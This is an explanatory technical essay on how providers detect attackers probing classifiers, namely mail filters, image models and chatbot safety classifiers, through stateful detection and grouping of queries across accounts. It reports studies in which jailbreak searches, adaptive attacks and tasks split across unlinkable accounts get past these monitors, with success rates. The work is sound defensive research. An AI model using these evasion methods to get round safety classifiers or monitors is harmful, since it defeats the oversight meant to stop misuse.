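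McKenzie and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for the sceptics' view. Their substitute used classifiers built on Alibaba's Qwen3, while the target's classifiers used Google's Gemma 2 and more detailed instructions. An attack prepared on the substitute worked on the target a third of the time. If classifiers built on different companies' models share so many weaknesses, two successive versions of the same classifier probably share more.

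### Measurements that would settle the question

A provider can test for leaks by sending itself thousands of messages whose verdicts it knows, half of them blocked. It records everything a client could observe, including error codes, response times, dropped connections and what arrives in a second account, and trains a program to guess the verdicts from these signals. If the program is right only half the time on 10,000 new messages, the provider can be fairly confident that nobody using the same signals could do better than 51%. At 51% accuracy, an attacker would need to send about 13,500 copies of a message to be 99% sure of its verdict.

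Such a test covers only the signals that the provider thinks to record. Böck and colleagues found that checking error codes and timing was not enough, because some servers' leaks showed only in the state of the connection. When there are many comparisons, chance differences can also look like leaks. *Isonomy* reports three results above the level expected from noise, about as many as chance alone would produce in that many tests.

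To measure how much secrecy helps, researchers would need to run the same attack on the same target with the same budget, varying only what the attacker sees. One group would see which stage blocked each request, another would see only that it was blocked, and a third would get no reply until the end. The difference between McKenzie and colleagues' 71% and 33% doesn't measure this because too much else changed as well.

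The value of replacing the classifier is easier to measure, at least for the provider. It can save messages that got past one version and test how many still get past each later version. The team that collects these messages should never share them with the people who train the classifier. Otherwise the new version will have learned to block exactly those messages, and the test will understate how common the remaining gaps are.

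## Whether a series of probes can be recognised across accounts

Penalties for flagged queries deter an attacker only if the provider can tell which queries belong together. Recovering the linear mail filter by binary search draws about 320 flags. If the provider closes an account at its seventh flag, an attacker with 54 accounts can stop at six flags on each and finish the search without losing any. If the provider could tell that all the flagged messages came from one campaign, it could apply the seven-flag limit to the whole campaign, which would reach the limit after about 14 messages.

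To recognise a campaign, a system has to judge each query together with earlier ones. Researchers call this stateful detection.

### Judging messages as a group

Recent systems for text work roughly as follows:

1. A model converts each message into a vector, a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The system compares the new vector with those of earlier messages.
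3. If the message is close enough to an existing group, it joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
4. Once a group reaches a certain size, a second model reads several of its messages together and decides whether they look like an attack.
5. If they do, the system acts on every later message that joins the group, whichever account sent it.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

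$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a phisher's draft has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a reworded draft has (0.8, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.96. A shop's newsletter at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0 against the first draft and 0.28 against the second. With a threshold of 0.6, the two drafts form one group and the newsletter starts another. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more.

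This method is well suited to detecting searches for a decision boundary because their queries resemble each other. In a binary search, every message lies between the same two starting points. An attacker who changed many other things at once would not know which change had flipped the verdict.

### From one account's history to everybody's

The first work on recognising a series of probes dealt with pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a system that keeps a separate history of the pictures each account submits. A neural network reduces each picture to 256 numbers, and the system measures the average distance between a new picture and the 50 most similar ones in the account's history. If the average is below a threshold, the provider closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1%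 of ordinary pictures.

One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries to disguise a picture and triggered 288 detections, so the attacker would have used up 288 accounts. The most effective attack the researchers designed to avoid detection still triggered 97 detections.

This system cannot flag anything until an account has sent 50 pictures, so an attacker can send 50 queries from each new account without being flagged. That mattered less when attacks took thousands of queries. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues found that a newer hard-label attack needed only 146 queries on average, which an attacker could spread over three accounts.

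*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each picture with those from all users, so opening more accounts does not help the attacker. The system rounds off the pixel values, applies a one-way hash to short runs of neighbouring pixels, and keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint. Nearly identical pictures share most of their fingerprints. If a new picture's fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one, the system rejects the query. It usually detected an attack within two to six queries, and none of the standard attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

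Li and colleagues also considered closing accounts, or sending misleading answers, which would have taken more computing and record-keeping. They chose to reject queries partly because this does an honest user little harm, but rejection stops an attacker only if the system rejects most of the attack's queries.

### A visible block is another oracle

An attacker can also learn from a rejection that the query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues designed attacks that use the detector's responses to work out how it judges similarity. They tested these attacks on four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the system of Chen and colleagues. Against each defence, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. At commercial prices, the extra queries would have cost at most about $18.

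When the researchers made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.9% of ordinary pictures instead of 0.2%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the trade-off between detecting attacks and wrongly flagging ordinary queries, and derives upper limits on the detection rates of a general class of such systems.

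Feng and colleagues also ran a small test on film reviews. Blacklight cut a standard attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, but an adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time. The adapted attack changed a fifth of the words on average, which a phisher might not be able to do without making the lure less convincing.

If a detector visibly blocks queries, an attacker can use the blocks to learn how the provider recognises probing campaigns, just as they use the server check's verdicts to learn how that check recognises phishing.

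Chen and colleagues anticipated a slow version of this problem. An attacker could send 51 pictures from a new account and see whether the provider closed it, which would reveal one bit about how the detector measures similarity. Choosing the pictures more cleverly could raise this to about 5.6 bits per account, but the researchers thought an attacker would still need thousands of accounts to learn anything useful.

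They also calculated the effect of delaying the closure of a suspicious account until its number of queries reaches the next power of two. For an account that sends no more than about a million queries, the timing of the closure can then reveal at most 4.4 bits. But the delay also gives the attacker up to twice as many queries per account, so an attack might need only half as many accounts.

### Searches and security cameras

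Similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack, because some honest customers also send near-identical queries. A security camera may send thousands of pictures of the same car park.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, add a second test. Their system first collects similar pictures, much as Blacklight does. It then looks at the scores that the classifier gave them, in the order in which they arrived. In a search, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. The researchers expected no such trend in a camera's scores. To tell the two apart, they use the Ljung–Box test, which calculates

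$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures in the group, $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores that are $k$ places apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. If $Q$ is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the system flags the group.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the system caught essentially all the queries from five kinds of attack, with a false positive rate of 6%. Blacklight caught 91% and had a false positive rate of 42%, which was high mostly because the researchers had included many camera stills. When they tuned Blacklight to avoid these false alarms, it caught only 54% of the attack queries. They report that the first stage of their system also withstood the attack designed by Feng and colleagues.

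A mail provider could use the second test without showing anyone a score, because its server would still have the scores. A shop that sends the same newsletter every week should get steady scores, while the scores of a phisher's drafts should move towards the threshold. But Lee and colleagues tested only pictures, so this is a guess about mail.

### Grouping requests to a chatbot

Text is harder to group than pictures because an attacker can reword a request freely. Many honest people also ask a chatbot the same thing, so a system has to decide whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

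*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well grouping requests stops an attacker who probes a classifier repeatedly, using the method from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). One language model judged each request by itself. The system also grouped the requests, and when a group had five members, a second language model read a sample of them together. If the second model judged the group harmful, the system blocked every later request that joined that group.

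The researchers chose 35 kinds of harmful request, on subjects such as weapons, cybercrime and hate speech. They ran two attacks whose only feedback was whether the system had blocked each query. One was UK AISI's search from February 2026, with up to 250,000 queries for each kind of request, and the other was a version of PAIR, with up to 9,600.

| | Each query judged alone | Queries also judged in groups |
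|---|---|---|
| Success of UK AISI's search | 77% | 0% |
| Success of PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| Harmless queries blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

Grouping defeated UK AISI's search because the search's queries were so alike. The system typically blocked each group within a few queries, after which every answer was "block" and revealed nothing new. A second design, which also grouped requests by model-written summaries, stopped the same search completely too.

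Attacks that the researchers adapted to the defence succeeded up to 100% of the time.

The defence had no account information, such as account age or payment details, which a real provider could use to link queries or to excuse long-standing customers. The researchers built it themselves from general-purpose models, and no company had deployed it. They measured the success rates with no other traffic, and counted an attack as successful if the classifier let the harmful request through, whatever the chatbot would have replied.

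The false alarms are a serious problem. At a service with a million harmless requests a day, grouping would raise the number wrongly blocked from 3,500 to 35,000. The researchers measured the false-alarm rate on public collections of chats and suggest that better instructions for the second model might lower it. A provider could also respond to a suspicious group with a milder measure than a block, such as a rate limit.

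### Harmful tasks split between accounts

Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for a different kind of campaign, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and submits each from a different account. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its coding tool against thirty targets and disguised the operation as a series of small defensive jobs. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

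To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack of this kind and hid it among records of ordinary coding and web conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught between 81% and 87% of campaigns while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which looked at one conversation at a time, caught 75% of campaigns while refusing 2.7% of the harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of campaigns and the standard one caught 55%, with both refusing about 1.5% of the harmless conversations.

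The new monitor caught 85% of campaigns in the larger test while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns. Grouping added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, because the second model rarely had to process anything.

The monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large service has much more harmless traffic than these tests did. In the earlier example where one item in 10,000 is bad, the local check cuts the harmless items per bad one from 9,999 to 99, which is close to the ratio in the larger test. However, the harmless items that remain would be harder than most to tell from an attack.

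Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor spent two months trying to get past it, making more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. The testers kept reusing variants of the same jailbreak after switching accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often when it had processed more related activity from other sessions. This is encouraging for a provider that wants to recognise probes, but Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works very hard at disguise can still hide evidence.

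### When nothing links the accounts

Unlike the probes in a search, which usually resemble each other, the pieces of a divided task can all look different. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, study attackers who ask only for things that honest users also want, use accounts that the service cannot connect, and combine the answers elsewhere.

Suppose three accounts each ask a chatbot one ordinary programming question. The accounts might belong to one attacker or to three strangers. If the service's records would look exactly the same in both cases, the service cannot determine which is true by analysing them. It can only refuse everybody, refuse nobody, or choose at random.

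The service does better if honest users keep coming back through accounts it recognises while the attacker uses new ones. It can then refuse some requests from newcomers at little cost to everyone else. Sun and colleagues prove that this advantage fades if the attacker can try again after a refusal. Let $\beta$ be the share of honest requests for the same material that the service refuses, counting repeated requests. Let $d$ be the share it would have to refuse to stop every attack if nobody retried, and let $R$ be the number of attempts the attacker can make at each piece. Even the best possible defence then lets through at least this share of attacks:

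$$\max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,[R - (R-1)\beta]}\right\}.$$

In one example $d$ is about 0.8%, so a service that refuses 1% of honest requests can stop every attack that doesn't retry. But 37% of attacks succeed if the attacker can try twice, 84% with eight attempts and 92% with sixteen. The proof assumes that the attacker's requests look just like honest ones at every attempt.

The researchers then tested ten defences on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same code. They allowed each defence to refuse at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On new types of task, with plenty of honest requests for the same code, the defences that stayed within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second. When such honest requests were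 rare, the best defence let through 40% of attacks on the first attempt and 84% within five attempts.

In a simulation, attackers who adapted to visible "allow" and "block" answers had a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who never changed their approach. The service could not learn from the same answers, because a block does not show whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

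Someone probing the mail filter is easier to catch than these attackers, because the drafts in a search resemble each other and the server check flags many of them. The result is more worrying for a provider that hopes to link accounts through behaviour alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that it needs something else, such as reliable evidence of identity, a real cost for each new account, or privacy-preserving credentials, which could let people prove they are entitled to an account without revealing who they are. Each of these makes the service less private or harder to join.

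### What the provider has to keep

A provider can recognise a series of probes only if it keeps a record of what people sent. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping users' pictures longer than necessary risks their privacy. Their system stores 256 numbers for each picture instead. At the highest rate that Google's image service then allowed, 100 hours of one user's queries would take up about 5.5 gigabytes in this form.

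Blacklight stores even less about each picture. It mixes a secret value into its hashes so that outsiders cannot easily reverse them, and it can clear the history and change the secret value every day. But a shorter history is easier for an attacker to wait out. An attacker with one account who wanted to avoid all 97 detections by Chen and colleagues' system would have to let the history expire 97 times. That would take more than 13 months if the provider kept queries for 100 hours, and just over three months if it kept them for a day.

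Grouping text by meaning is more intrusive because the second model has to read what people wrote. In the mail example, a suspicious group might contain a phisher's drafts and several real letters from a bank. The provider would have to keep them all in readable form for at least a while and show them together to the second model. The model could read summaries instead, as in Sabolić and colleagues' second design, but a summary of a private letter can still reveal a lot.

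The local check limits the intrusion because messages it clears never reach the server, so the provider doesn't have to store them. If the provider extended the server check to all mail to catch more campaigns, it would lose this benefit.

### Grouping without a visible block

A provider could group queries without revealing the result. Attackers would then see no rejections that could help them learn how the grouping works, and the attacks that Feng and colleagues designed depend on such reactions. No published study appears to have tested this, so the possible gain is only inferred. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' calculation about delayed bans.

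The mail provider could keep returning its true verdict on each message and only record which messages belong together. The attacker would still learn how the server check works, since the verdicts would remain visible. But the provider would know that someone was mapping the classifier, and could replace the classifier before the real campaign began or close all the accounts involved at the end of the month.

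The server could also answer "block" to every later message in the group, using the same notice as for any other block. This would end the search, as it did in Sabolić and colleagues' tests, but the attacker would soon suspect something. If half the messages in a search normally pass, ten blocks in a row would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand.

Random answers might be less obvious at first, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker could detect them by studying the pattern of responses. A random answer could also let a bad message through.

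Grouping would also make mistakes harder to explain. If the provider dropped an honest person's mail because it resembled a stranger's, a truthful explanation would have to refer to messages that person had never seen.
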